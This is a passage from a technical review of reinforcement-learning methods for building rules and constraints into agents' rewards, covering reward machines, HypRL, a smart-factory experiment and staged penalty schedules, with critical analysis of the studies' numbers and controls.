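If every agent is certain to succeed, so is the team. Otherwise, the guarantee weakens quickly as the team grows. If each agent succeeds 95% of the time, a team of three succeeds at least 85% of the time and a team of ten at least 50%. The lower bound for a team of twenty-five is zero.

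The 2026 article also removes the need to write the team's machine by hand. The user supplies a coarse model of the environment and a formula for the task. A program called a model checker then searches for a joint strategy that achieves the task, and the method turns this strategy into machines. In the button task and in a task where ten agents must meet and then go to separate goals, agents learned about as fast with the generated machines as with those of Neary and colleagues. With twenty-five agents, training took about as many steps as with ten, but the search for the strategy took 23 hours.

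In another test, two agents had to catch three moving targets in a set order, in a world with continuous positions and speeds. Agents trained separately learned the task, but a pair trained together, with the same rewards the team's reward machine would give, never completed it during training. However, the pair trained together had no reward machine to track its progress, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of training separately.

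It is less clear how well the method handles constraints between agents. The proofs assume that every agent can observe when the team breaks a rule. But a robot that trains alone never meets anyone in the corridor, so it can't learn from experience to keep out of the other's way. The strategy has to prevent such conflicts in advance, for example by making robot 2 wait until robot 1 is at the door. The article's benchmark for "never do this" rules, an office with decorations that must not break, has only one agent.

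### Tasks for each agent and tasks for all

Training agents separately doesn't suit every specification, and a single machine for the whole team soon becomes too large. If each of N agents works through K subtasks at its own pace, a central machine needs on the order of K^N states to track their progress, which is 59,049 for ten agents and three subtasks. *DistSPECTRL* (Eappen and Jagannathan, 2022) avoids this by giving each agent its own copy of the machine, so the number of states grows only as N·K, which is 30 in the same example.

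This works because the specification language separates local statements, which concern a single agent (such as a warehouse robot reaching a shelf), from global ones, which concern the whole team (such as all robots standing at the inspection point at the same time). An agent works through local subtasks without regard to the other agents. At a global subtask, or at a choice that affects a later global subtask, it waits for the others to catch up, and the team picks the next subtask by majority vote. The reward gives partial credit, so a run that gets further through the subtasks never scores lower than one that stops earlier.

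Eappen and Jagannathan compared this with one central machine and with agents that received the same reward but couldn't see the state of their own machine. The figures are the percentages of runs that satisfied the whole specification after training.

| Task | Own machine | Machine state hidden | Central machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents meet at one point, then at another | 99.62 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
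| Three agents reach a point separately, then meet twice | 97.59 | 71.94 | 96.81 |
| The same, after choosing one of two first stops | 97.31 | 0.00 | 90.78 |
| Eight agents in the game StarCraft II retreat together and then move into range, three times over | 86.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The middle column shows that the agents needed to know how far they had got, as well as a well-graded reward. With three agents the central machine did nearly as well as the separate ones, and it failed completely only with eight. Scale was still a problem with separate machines. Even with six agents, the researchers found it crucial to train groups of two first and then merge them into larger ones.

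The trained agents are not fully independent either, since checking a global statement requires knowing every agent's position. All the specifications in these experiments are lists of goals. The language has an operator for conditions that must hold throughout, but none of the tests use it, so the high percentages measure how well the agents coordinate, not whether they obey prohibitions.

### Relations between agents' paths

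Some requirements concern how one agent's path relates to another's. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) gives the example of a firefighter and a medic in a burning area. The medic must not enter a burning zone until the firefighter has put out the fire, and the two must stay within radio range. The method uses HyperLTL, which extends temporal logic with "for all" and "there exists" over whole paths. The designer can then require that for every path of the firefighter there is a path of the medic that meets the requirements. The medic's behaviour becomes a function of the firefighter's, and the method learns both together.

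HypRL's reward is the margin by which the paths so far satisfy or miss the formula. Again, "and" takes the minimum, "eventually" the maximum over time and "always" the minimum over time. Hsu and colleagues wrote several rewards by hand for the fire scenario and used the best one as the baseline, with the same learning algorithm. On a 3 × 3 grid, the agents needed 787 steps on average to rescue all victims with the hand-written reward and 144 with HypRL. On a 5 × 5 grid, the hand-written reward led to no rescue within 10,000 steps, while the agents needed about 8,058 with HypRL, which is still extremely slow for 25 cells.

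In a second experiment, which bears more directly on compliance, two agents had to reach their goals on four maps without colliding. The experiment compared training with an existing algorithm alone, with that algorithm plus a shield that blocks unsafe moves, and with that algorithm plus HypRL's reward. The table gives average steps and, after the slash, average collisions, over ten training runs of 1,000 episodes.

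| Map | Algorithm alone | With a shield | With HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 27.95 / 0.19 | 17.4 / 0 | 7.58 / 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.46 / 0.28 | 75.2 / 0 | 11.90 / 0.53 |
| SUNY | 11.99 / 0.01 | 11.50 / 0 | 12.48 / 0 |
| MIT | 41.28 / 0.2 | 33.46 / 0 | 23.20 / 0 |

HypRL's agents were much faster than the shielded ones on three maps. On two of those maps they also collided, on average more often than agents trained without any help, although the uncertainties are large enough that this difference may be due to chance. The extra speed could be worth the collisions if the ban on them is a soft constraint, but if it is a hard one, only the shield satisfied it on every map.

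A possible explanation is that the reward takes the minimum of its parts. A collision has the value −1, and an agent that has never been closer than six cells to its goal contributes 1 − 6 = −5, so the minimum is −5 with or without the collision. By these definitions, a collision begins to lower the reward only after both agents have come within one cell of their goals, which may take many steps. A formula can therefore include a constraint in full even though breaking it barely changes the reward.

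HypRL's policies need a view of the whole environment, so the method does not yet support agents that act only on their own observations, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Formulas without a deadline

Temporal logic can describe behaviour that goes on forever, but translating such specifications into rewards has limits that no better algorithm can remove. Suppose a robot must eventually reach a room. It can take a door that leads there half the time and otherwise locks it out for good, or it can wait at a second door that opens with a probability of 1% at each step. Waiting eventually succeeds with probability 1, so it is the best policy for the formula. But if the robot receives a reward of 1 for every step spent in the room, with a discount factor of 0.95, the expected discounted reward is 9.5 for taking the first door and about 3.0 for waiting, so a robot that maximises reward takes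 the first door.

A discount factor above 0.99 would correct this, but if the second door opened less often, the factor would have to be even higher. Jothimurugan and colleagues report a theorem that for some formulas, no discounted reward works in every environment, whatever the discount factor. Suitable factors exist for a given environment, but choosing one requires knowing the transition probabilities, which the robot is supposed to learn.

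For ordinary discounted rewards, some algorithms find a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the environment and the desired accuracy. No algorithm can guarantee this for "eventually reach the goal". For example, suppose a robot is waiting at lift A, and a one-way gate leads to lift B. In one building, lift A never comes and lift B comes with a chance of one in a million per step. In another building, lift A comes with that chance and lift B never comes. With unlimited time, the robot is certain to succeed at the right lift and certain to fail at the wrong one, but after ten thousand steps of training the two buildings will almost always have looked identical. For any number of samples fixed in advance, the chance of a lift coming can be small enough that the buildings still look identical.

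The usual response is to set a deadline. If the first H steps determine whether a run satisfies the formula, the designer can represent the formula exactly with a reward after H steps of 1 for satisfying it and 0 otherwise, and the guarantees hold again. Most practical specifications can have a deadline. For example, the delivery robots' shift ends in the evening. Guarantees are also possible without a deadline if the designer knows a lower limit for the non-zero probabilities in the environment. The lift example works only because there is no such limit.

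### Formulas too coarse to learn from

The exact reward for a formula with a deadline is the sparsest possible, a single reward at the end. Partial credit for subtasks helps, but it can mislead the agent if the formula leaves out something important about the environment. In a warehouse example from Jothimurugan and colleagues, a robot must pass through either of two corners and then reach a room, but only one corner leads to the room. The formula treats both corners alike, so the robot gets the same partial credit at either. A robot that first learns to reach the wrong corner may never get any further.

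Their remedy, an algorithm called DiRL, turns the formula into a graph whose edges are subtasks, such as getting from the start to a corner without touching an obstacle. It trains a separate policy for each edge, estimates how often that policy succeeds, and picks the route with the highest product of success rates. The dead end then appears as an edge with a success rate near zero. DiRL is not guaranteed to find the best policy, but it outperformed earlier methods on a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects, using fewer than 400,000 samples.

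Specifying the task in more detail also has drawbacks. In the office with the decorations, the agent must bring both coffee and mail to a desk. The machine that Varricchione and colleagues generated requires the agent to fetch the mail before the coffee, whereas an older hand-written machine allows either order. The agent learned faster from the stricter machine with plain Q-learning, but faster from the more permissive one with an algorithm that reuses each experience for every state of the machine. The stricter machine also rules out fetching the coffee first, even when that would be shorter.

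## The smart factory experiment

The studies of logical formulas mostly compare ways of writing a reward that stays fixed during training. Ritz and colleagues, from LMU Munich and Siemens, also varied when the constraints enter the reward. They trained some teams of agents on the full specification from the first episode and others on a staged reward that ends with the same weights. Their experiment is the closest to a direct test of the full-specification reward among the work discussed so far.

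### The factory

The smart factory is a simulated plant that produces made-to-order items. Machines of several types stand on a 5 × 5 grid, and each agent carries one item. An item needs four randomly chosen tasks, split into two "buckets" of two. The agent can do the tasks within a bucket in either order, but it must finish the first bucket before starting the second. All agents begin at an entry on the left and should end at an exit on the right. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, queue for the machine at its position, or do nothing. A machine processes one item per step, and an agent can't do anything else while it is in a queue.

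Agents have little room to manoeuvre. They can move only along marked paths between cells. The entry and the exit can hold the whole team, and four well-connected cells can hold half of it, but every other cell holds a single agent. Outside the entry and exit, agents can therefore pass each other only at those four cells. Teams of up to four agents solve the factory without much trouble. With six or eight, the agents start to compete for machines and path segments, and some have to give way. The researchers tried several layouts and reported the hardest one.

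The experiment uses the specification described earlier. Agents should finish quickly, use the right machines, keep to the paths and avoid collisions. The one hard constraint is that they must freeze during an emergency signal.

The experiment trained agents with three algorithms. The simplest was the deep Q-network, or DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Each agent had its own DQN and received its own reward. The other two algorithms, VDN and QMIX, trained on one reward for the whole team. Every run lasted 5,000 episodes of at most 50 steps, and each result is the mean over ten independently trained networks with a 95% confidence interval. The paper presents nearly all its results as curves, so the comparisons below give the direction of each difference but not its exact size.

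### The reward schemes

Ritz and colleagues compared seven reward schemes. The table lists how much each event adds to or subtracts from an agent's reward, and which schemes include it.

| Event | Effect on the reward | Schemes that count it |
|---|---|---|
| Item completed | +5.0 | Only r0 |
| Task finished | +1.0 | All except r0 |
| Each step | −0.1 | All |
| Machine use | −0.2 | r2 and r5, and rx later in training |
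| Path violation | −0.1 | r3, r5 and rx |
| Collision | −0.4 | r4 and r5, and rx later in training |
| Emergency violation | −1.0 | r5, and rx later in training |

Schemes r0 and r1 cover only the task. Under r0, an agent receives no positive reward until it happens to finish all four tasks in a permitted order, whereas r1 rewards each task separately. Schemes r2, r3 and r4 each add one constraint to r1. Scheme r5 is the full-specification reward. Scheme rx is the staged reward, but it includes the path penalty throughout, so even its first stage covers more than the task.

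One row is ambiguous. The paper's text describes the machine term as a way to stop agents from using the wrong machine, but its table labels the term a "machine operation cost", and the formula multiplies it by the number of machines used. If the term also applies to correct uses, an agent under r5 loses 0.8 for the four uses it can't avoid, and a finished task is worth 0.8 instead of 1.0.

### One constraint at a time

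The first scenario used four DQN agents. The researchers tested each penalty on its own at several strengths (0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, judging by the curve labels) and compared the results with r1.

Training converged with every reward scheme except r0. Small penalties were enough to minimize wrong machine use and path violations, but collisions required larger ones. The path penalty had no effect on how many steps the team needed, and the collision penalty slowed learning only when it was large. The machine penalty added time, and larger penalties added more. This fits the reading that agents are also penalized for correct uses, since a finished task would then earn only 0.2 at a weight of 0.8.

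Combining the penalties in r5 clearly reduced the total number of violations, and the four agents still finished in about as many steps as with r1. This is the study's best result for the full-specification reward. It also confirms that a penalty can help real learners follow a rule that the task already implies, since the agents trained with r1 were still queueing at wrong machines at the end of training.

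Collisions probably need a larger penalty because they depend on what somebody else does. A missing path is always missing, so an agent that knows the layout avoids the violation for free. Whether the next cell will be free is often uncertain. Suppose it turns out to be occupied with probability p. Waiting costs one step, which is 0.1. Trying to move costs nothing extra if the cell is free, but if it is occupied the agent loses the step and pays the collision penalty θ as well. Leaving discounting aside, trying is the better choice if

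p·(0.1 + θ) < 0.1.

With a penalty of 0.1, the agent should take the chance whenever the cell is more likely to be free than occupied, but with a penalty of 0.4, only if the cell is free more than 80% of the time.

This calculation also casts some doubt on the paper's claim that the soft constraints don't oppose the task. Nobody gains from a collision, but a team that sometimes risks one may well be faster than a team that never does, as long as the agents can't fully predict each other. The ban on collisions would then conflict mildly with the task, which it would not do for an agent working alone.

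Ritz and colleagues suggest using such experiments to revise the specification, since it may not have to include a requirement that isn't needed in the reward. That seems risky, because a rule that is unnecessary in a forgiving simulator can be essential in a real factory.

### Eight agents

In the second scenario, the researchers doubled the team to eight agents and trained it with all three algorithms. With each algorithm, scheme r5 again led to fewer violations than r1, but unlike the team of four, the larger team needed more steps to finish under r5.

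Some algorithms benefited more than others. VDN teams committed fewer violations than DQN teams with r1 but more with r5, and QMIX teams committed the most under both schemes. The credit problem of a shared reward could explain these differences, since a DQN agent is penalised only for its own collisions. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the reward signal, because it included no DQN agents with a shared reward. VDN and QMIX also used the settings chosen for DQN. Independent learning did better here with more informative rewards, but the comparison doesn't establish that it is better suited to constraints than centralised training.

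The third scenario added the staged scheme. Agents trained with rx received the remaining constraint terms in two steps, at episodes 2,000 and 3,000. The paper doesn't specify which terms were added at which step. All the rx curves spike at both points.

| Algorithm | Violations with rx | Steps to finish with rx |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Nearly as few as with r5 | Close to r1 and clearly fewer than with r5 |
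| VDN | Nearly as few as with r5 | More than with r1, slightly fewer than with r5 |
| QMIX | Nearly as few as with r5, but reached more slowly | Between r1 and r5 |

Staging removed most of the performance loss from the constraints for DQN, but very little of it for VDN. Ritz and colleagues report that the changes of reward disrupted VDN's convergence, and they conclude that the timing and size of the added terms probably matter a lot. They did not vary the timing systematically, so the paper offers no guidance on how to choose it.

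### The emergency signal

The fourth scenario included the hard constraint. Six DQN agents worked in a factory where an emergency signal sometimes required everyone to freeze. One group trained with r5 throughout. The other started with rx, and this time the researchers added all the missing terms at once, around episode 2,500.

The r5 teams learned not to violate the hard constraint and committed few soft violations, but they failed to finish within the 50 steps. The rx teams finished in time and, after the reward changed, also reduced both kinds of violation to a minimum. The paper concludes that the staged reward, unlike the full-specification reward, resolved the target conflict.

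The r5 teams complied well, but they may have learned to do very little rather than to stop for the signal, since an agent that never moves also obeys an order to freeze. The paper does not report how many tasks these teams completed, which would help distinguish the two explanations. The performance measure can't distinguish them either, because a team with five finished agents and one straggler gets the same score as a team that stood at the entry for the whole episode.

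For the rx teams, the paper gives only average violations, without the number of episodes that had at least one. That number matters because "minimising" violations of a hard constraint is not the same as preventing them.

The paper also leaves out how often the signal comes on, how long it lasts and exactly what an agent observes. If agents couldn't perceive the signal, the only way to obey it would be to stand still all the time. The rx results suggest that agents could perceive it, because otherwise they could hardly have finished their tasks with so few violations.

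### A bad reward or bad learning?

The r5 result has two possible explanations. The penalties may have been so large that standing around was the best policy under r5, in which case the designer chose the wrong reward. Or finishing the job may have earned more under r5, and the agents failed to discover how to do it. Because r5 and rx end with the same weights, any given joint policy earns the same return under both. If the policy the rx teams learned earns more than the one the r5 teams learned, the second explanation is right.

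The learners in this scenario did not discount, so their rewards add up. If the signal lasts ten steps and every agent freezes, each agent finishes ten steps later and loses 10 × 0.1 = 1.0. An agent that keeps working during those ten steps loses 10 × 1.0 = 10. Obeying the signal is therefore clearly better, as long as there is enough time left.

Close to the time limit, a delay can also make an agent lose task rewards. Suppose that freezing would make an agent finish its last task at step 51, one step too late. If it breaks the rule for one step instead, it gains 1.0 for the task and loses 1.0 for the violation, so its net gain is zero. An agent can finish at most one task per step, so if everyone else's schedule shifts along with its own, k steps of violation can save at most k tasks. They usually save fewer, because the agent has to travel between machines. If correct machine use also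 carries a penalty of 0.2, breaking the rule leads to a net loss. A crowded factory might be an exception, because an agent that moves while the others stand still could skip a long queue. To benefit, it would have to save more than ten steps or more than one task for each step of violation.

The weights therefore favour freezing, but they favour finishing more. Leaving aside machine costs, an agent that stands still for 50 steps ends up with −5.0. One that completes three tasks by the end of the episode has 3 − 5 = −2.0. An agent that completes all four in 45 steps without any violation has 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, assuming that step penalties stop once it has finished. This order holds even under the strictest reading of the machine cost.

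The rx teams showed that finishing with few violations was possible in this factory. Their policy therefore probably earns more under r5's weights than the policy the r5 teams found, which suggests that learning failed. This is uncertain because of the missing numbers. In the example above, an agent gains 1.5 by finishing instead of missing its last task, so it is still ahead with one remaining emergency violation but behind with two. The rx teams were far ahead if nearly all the r5 agents were missing several tasks, but if each r5 team was only one task short, a couple of violations in the whole rx team would be enough to cancel the advantage.

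The argument is weaker for the slower r5 teams of eight agents. Some of their slowness may be caution about uncertain cells, justified by the collision penalty. But the DQN teams trained with rx were clearly faster with nearly as few violations, and speed has a large effect on a large team's total reward. If all eight agents are penalized 0.1 per step until the last one is done, finishing five steps sooner adds 8 × 5 × 0.1 = 4.0 to the total, as much as ten collisions subtract. The rx teams probably earned more total reward here as well, though the curves don't allow an exact calculation.

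Ritz and colleagues suspect that learning failed because some reward terms interfere with exploration, which makes them unsuitable for the beginning of training. The emergency signal could have this effect. An untrained agent picks at random among six actions, and only doing nothing is certain to obey the signal. If the other five all count as violations, a random choice lowers its reward by 0.83 on average at every step of the emergency, on top of the step cost. Like the delivery robot in the crowded corridor, the agent may learn to stand still before it learns what moving can achieve. An agent that has trained on rx for 2,500 episodes can already do the job and only has to learn when to interrupt it.

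### What else differed between the runs

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the rx runs also benefited from two resets that the r5 runs didn't get. Whenever the researchers changed the reward, they set the exploration rate back to 0.25, so that agents again chose a quarter of their actions at random. They also reset the optimiser's momentum, the running average of past adjustments that it uses when it updates the network.

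Either reset could matter on its own. A fresh burst of random actions might help a team that has settled into doing too little. The r5 agents may also have explored very little in the first place. According to the paper, their exploration rate fell over about 1,000 steps. If these are environment steps, the decline ended after roughly 20 of the 5,000 episodes. If they are episodes, which the paper elsewhere also calls steps, it lasted for a fifth of the training.

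*Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) reports that resetting the optimiser was enough to improve the video game scores of DQN and of Rainbow, a more advanced relative. The DQN agents in that study used Adam, as did the factory agents. But the study reset the optimiser repeatedly during training, whereas the factory runs had only one or two resets, so the size of the benefit may be quite different.

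Another difference put rx at a disadvantage. Each learner stored up to 20,000 past experiences to learn from. With at most 50 steps per episode, this covers at least 400 episodes if every agent has its own store. The paper doesn't mention emptying the store or recalculating the old rewards when the reward changed. If the old experiences stayed there with their original rewards, the agents spent hundreds of episodes after each change learning partly from rewards that no longer applied. This may explain some of the spikes, and perhaps some of VDN's trouble.

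A control would be to train teams with r5 from the start and give them the same resets at the same episodes. If these teams still failed to finish, the timing of the penalties would be the likely cause. If they finished, the resets would explain at least part of the advantage that Ritz and colleagues attribute to staging.

The study also lacks a control for the target conflict. In the emergency scenario, rx delayed the machine and collision penalties as well as the emergency penalty. The r5 teams might therefore have failed because of the hard constraint, because six agents faced all the penalties at once, or both. Separating these explanations would require a run with six agents, r5 and no emergency signal, and another with all the soft penalties from the start and only the emergency penalty delayed. Without such runs, the study shows that full weights from the start can coincide with failure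 when there is a target conflict, but not that the conflict caused the failure.

The emergency scenario also used only DQN, the algorithm for which staging had worked best with eight agents and the only one with individual rewards. Since staging helped VDN so little in the third scenario, it's unclear whether a VDN or QMIX team would have handled the emergency signal any better under rx.

The two schemes also differ during training, because rx has no penalty for working through an emergency in the first half of the run. Violations during that period would matter in a real factory, but a comparison of only the final policies would leave them out.

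### A shaping guarantee with nothing to preserve

The paper presents its rewards as inspired by potential-based shaping, but the invariance theorem doesn't support its results. Under the theorem, shaping preserves the best policies of an original task reward, and this experiment has no such reward. If the original reward is taken to be zero, every policy is equally good, and the theorem implies only that every policy remains equally good after shaping.

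In the emergency scenario, for example, the researchers took care to satisfy the theorem's conditions. They set the discount factor to 1.0 for both the learners and the shaping, and moved the agents to a final state with potential zero at the end of each episode. The potential Φ is the agent's running score, which starts at zero. The intermediate potentials cancel, so the rewards add up to Φ(s_end) − Φ(s₀) = 0.

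For example, an agent that finishes four tasks in 35 steps without a violation has a running score of 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. Moving to the final state resets the score to 0, which gives a reward of −0.5 and brings the total reward to 0. An agent that does nothing for 50 steps has a score of −5.0 and receives a reward of 5.0 at the end. Three emergency violations lower the score by 3.0 during the episode, and the final step adds that back too. As written, this reward gives the agents no reason to prefer any behaviour.

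But the agents did learn, and r5 and rx produced different behaviour. The program may have left the last transition out of the training, or moved the agents to the final state without applying the refund. It's also conceivable that the networks never fully learned to anticipate a correction that comes only at the end. The comparison of returns above assumes that the agents effectively learned from the ordinary rewards and penalties without the refund, which seems the most natural explanation of their behaviour.

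In the other three scenarios, the shaping used a discount factor of 1.0 and the learners used 0.95. Ritz and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch breaks the theoretical guarantee, but they argue from the fourth scenario that the practical effect is negligible. That scenario can't show whether they are right, because it also had a different number of agents and an emergency signal, and nobody ran it with both matched and mismatched discount factors.

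The mismatch turns out to be harmless for a different reason. If the learner discounts by γ and the shaping doesn't, an episode of T steps has the return

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)·[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ(s_T₋₁)] + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T).

The running score now counts at every step. Finishing a task early raises the score at more steps than finishing it late, and a violation lowers the score at every later step. This is an ordinary discounted sum of rewards and penalties, and it gives the agents a reason to work quickly and obey the rules.

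Ordinary rewards and penalties, written as differences of a score, reduced violations in a simulated factory. In a later paper from the same group, Altmann and colleagues describe this result less accurately, writing that training with potential-based reward shaping achieved compliance with functional and non-functional requirements in a cooperative team.

### The extended version

The team published an extended version, *Specification Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). According to its abstract, they again trained up to eight agents with DQN, VDN and QMIX in the smart factory, and concluded that building the requirements into the reward lets agents satisfy them. The abstract mentions no second environment or new learning algorithm.

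The emphasis seems to have changed. In *Capturing Dependencies within Machine Learning via a Formal Process Model*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2022) describe the extended work as a training method that adds the requirements to the reward step by step. They contrast it with "naive" approaches that fulfilled either the functional or the non-functional requirements, but never both. That criticism fits the r5 teams in the 2021 emergency scenario, which obeyed the rules and didn't finish, but not the four-agent teams of the same year, which had fewer violations with r5 than with r1 and finished just as fast.

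The same paper suggests another kind of staging for tasks that are too hard to learn at first, in which training starts with a few agents and gradually adds more. This would make sense in the factory because four agents learned the full specification from the start without losing speed, but it remained a proposal. The researchers wrote the schedules for rx by hand and had not yet built a physical counterpart to the simulated factory.

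## The case for adding constraints in stages

If penalties start too early, an agent can learn to stand still before it discovers that its task earns reward. The argument for staging is that an agent that already knows the task earns enough reward to outweigh some penalties, so it still has an incentive to do the task while it learns to satisfy the constraints.

Take the delivery robot in the crowded corridor, which loses 0.1 per step and 2 per bump. Suppose a shift lasts 100 steps and a delivery earns 5. An untrained robot that moves at random bumps into something 20 times per shift and delivers one parcel every 20 shifts. After training on deliveries alone, it delivers eight parcels per shift and has six bumps. Without discounting, its expected reward per shift is:

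| Robot | Moving, no bump penalty | Moving, with bump penalty | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −9.75 | −49.75 | −10 |
| Trained on deliveries | 30 | 18 | −10 |

Without the bump penalty, the untrained robot earns slightly more by moving than by standing still, but with the penalty it earns almost 40 points less. The penalty takes 12 points from the trained robot, but moving still earns it far more than standing still, and each bump it avoids adds 2 points. A careful robot with seven deliveries and no bumps would earn 25, so the trained robot can improve gradually from 18.

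By the same figures, staging stops helping when the penalty weight is too high. The untrained robot does better standing still at any weight above 0.0125, while the trained robot does better moving at weights up to about 6.7. At a weight of 10, the trained robot's six bumps would reduce its reward to −30, so it might stop moving before it learns to drive carefully, even though careful driving would still earn 25.

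### Two-stage rewards for single robots

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier uses of the idea. Hwangbo and colleagues (2019) trained a legged robot mainly to walk at first, then gradually increased the weight of the other costs. Leyendecker and colleagues (2022) found that agents trained directly on a reward with several constraints got stuck in poor solutions and were very sensitive to the individual weights. The researchers succeeded by raising the constraint weights as the agent improved at the task.

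Freitag and colleagues write the reward as

r = r_b + w_c·r_c,

where the base reward r_b covers the task, r_c covers the constraints, and w_c is the penalty weight. The agent first trains on r_b alone and later on the whole sum. They added this schedule to two standard algorithms, TD3 and SAC. Both train an "actor" network that chooses actions and a "critic" network that estimates the return those actions will bring. The program stores each experience with both rewards, so that after the switch the agent can reuse old experiences with the new reward.

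The switch happens automatically once the actor's loss, which is minus the critic's estimate for the actor's actions, has stayed below a threshold for 20,000 steps. In effect, this requires the critic's estimate of the return to be high enough, though the paper calls it a measure of how well the actor fits the critic. On the control tasks, the threshold corresponds to an estimated return of 50. A perfect agent could reach 100 with the discount factor used for SAC and 1,000 with the one used for TD3, so the same threshold was much easier to pass with TD3.

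The first tests used 15 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or running on two legs, with a constraint that penalised large actions. Each run lasted two million steps, and the results are averages over four random seeds. The table compares some of the scores at w_c = 1, with standard deviations.

| Task | TD3, full reward from the start | TD3, staged | SAC, full reward from the start | SAC, staged |
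|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin an object with a finger | −80 ± 1 | 561 ± 74 | −118 ± 2 | 630 ± 55 |
| Run on two legs | −61 ± 5 | 202 ± 126 | −103 ± 42 | 196 ± 45 |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 798 ± 226 | 847 ± 73 | 911 ± 10 | 914 ± 2 |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 388 ± 332 | 429 ± 357 | −76 ± 4 | −79 ± 2 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 867 ± 34 | 439 ± 760 | 407 ± 781 | 853 ± 19 |
| Swim as a fish | −801 ± 111 | −830 ± 135 | −65 ± 119 | −262 ± 296 |

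The score of −80 on the finger task suggests that the agent learned to keep still when it was given the full reward from the start. TD3 adds random noise to its actions during training, with an average size of about 0.08, and an episode has 1,000 steps. If the scores include this noise, an agent that tried to do nothing would score about −80. With staging, the agent learned to spin the object with moderate movements.

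Freitag and colleagues report that the benefit grew with the penalty weight. They found the same in a second test, where a mobile robot had to reach a goal among obstacles while keeping to a reference speed, accelerating gently and staying near a planned path. Robots trained in stages reached the goal more often than the others, especially at high weights, and satisfied the constraints about as well. The first stage worked best with task terms only, and adding any one constraint to it lowered the success rate. This may be relevant to the smart factory's scheme rx, whose first stage included the path penalty.

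All of these constraints are soft. The mobile robot's reward had no collision penalty, because earlier trials had suggested that such a penalty mainly hindered exploration and did not improve the final policy. A collision ends the episode before the robot can earn its reward for reaching the goal, so the rule against collisions is already implicit in the task.

In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026) later added four robot-arm tasks with constraints that rewarded smooth, gentle movements. They used the reward (1 − w)·r_base + w·r_aux, so more weight on the constraints meant less on the task. At w = 0.25, the average success rate was 62.1% with the full reward from the start and 97.6% with staging. At w = 0.75, both methods almost always failed.

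At such a high weight, doing very little may be the best policy, in which case no schedule can help. The same researchers met this problem with the mobile robot when they also reduced the reward for reaching the goal in the second stage, because SAC earned more reward by optimising the constraint terms alone. They therefore kept the goal reward at its full value throughout.

### Tasks that staging did not help

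The 2024 paper's conclusion that staging beat the full reward in almost all cases is too strong. With SAC at w_c = 1, the staged agents had a lower average score on six of the 15 tasks. The paper counts a difference as clear if the one-standard-deviation ranges don't overlap. By this standard, staging was clearly better only for the finger and the runner, with both algorithms and at both non-zero weights. It wasn't clearly worse on any task.

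Even this standard is lenient. At w_c = 0 there is no constraint to delay, so the two methods should be identical, yet the TD3 runners' average scores differed by 147 points and the ranges did not overlap. The runners' gain of 87 points at w_c = 0.5 is therefore unconvincing. Their gain of 263 at w_c = 1 is harder to attribute to chance, and the finger's gains are larger still.

Freitag and colleagues offer a sensible explanation of the pattern. Balancing a pole already requires small movements, so the constraint doesn't interfere with learning. On some other tasks, the agents failed to learn even without constraints, so delaying the constraints couldn't help. Staging was useful on tasks the agent could learn without the penalty but not when the penalty applied from the start.

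Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2024), in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found no particular advantage in a three-stage reward. Their simulated truck had to drive 2.2 km along a motorway among 15 cars. It earned €2.78 for arriving, less the costs of electricity and the driver's time, and was penalised €1,000 for a collision, a near-collision or leaving the road. The first stage included the safety penalties and the driver's time, the second added electricity, and the third added the reward for arriving. They also tried dividing the electricity and driver costs by the distance covered in each step. The table shows the results as percentages of trips, averaged over five trained models.

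| Outcome | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Full reward from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived, actual costs | 44.80 | 10.35 | 7.15 | 2.50 |
| Arrived, costs per metre | 57.45 | 49.15 | 73.50 | 73.25 |
| Crashed or left the road, costs per metre | 8.25 | 4.45 | 2.90 | 3.50 |

Changing the scale of the costs had a huge effect compared with staging, which made almost no difference. With the actual costs, driving slowly saved electricity, and the average speed fell from 11.4 to 3.8 metres per second when the second stage began.

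The actual costs also gave poor drivers a strong reason not to drive. A perfect trip earned a profit of about 0.46 euros, while a truck that stayed parked for the maximum of 500 steps would lose about 6.94 euros in driver's time. If parking were safe, driving would be better than parking only for a truck that crashed on fewer than about 0.74% of its trips. The result counts against the broader idea that adding reward terms gradually helps in any order, but it doesn't test learning the task first, because the safety penalties applied from the first step and the reward for arriving came last.

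### Skills that survive the switch

Staging might work because the networks have already been trained on the task, or because the stored experience contains successful episodes. Freitag and colleagues tested this on three tasks by erasing one or the other at the switch between stages. Erasing the networks substantially lowered performance, while erasing the stored experience made little difference. They conclude that the first stage mainly pretrains the networks. Their algorithm, unlike the smart factory's scheme rx, adds no burst of exploration at the switch, so staging can evidently help without one.

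The 2026 study complicates this conclusion, because SAC agents with erased networks reached a similar final performance on the finger task and one of the arm tasks after a period of instability. However, Freitag and colleagues used only two seeds. They also introduced the constraints gradually, over 200,000 steps, so a fresh network faced only a small penalty at first and could learn from the stored successful episodes, in effect briefly repeating the first stage.

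Networks trained on one objective sometimes become slow to learn another, a problem known as loss of plasticity. If the first stage had caused much of this, then after the switch, agents with fresh networks should have overtaken those that kept their trained networks, but they did not in either study. This evidence is indirect and comes from four tasks, each with one change of reward. A team might fare worse if its designer added five constraints one after another.

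There is better evidence that agents can lose the skill itself. In the task of swinging up a pole, staged SAC agents scored 725 when they trained with w_c = 0.5 but −79 with w_c = 1. The first stage is identical in both cases, so the second group had almost certainly learned to swing up the pole and then lost the skill. Freitag and colleagues calculated both scores with a weight of 1, so the agents trained with the smaller weight had found a much better policy even under the reward used to train the second group. The case resembles that of the delivery robot with a penalty weight of 10. Freitag and colleagues list such deterioration among the unsolved problems of their method.

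### When to switch, and how suddenly

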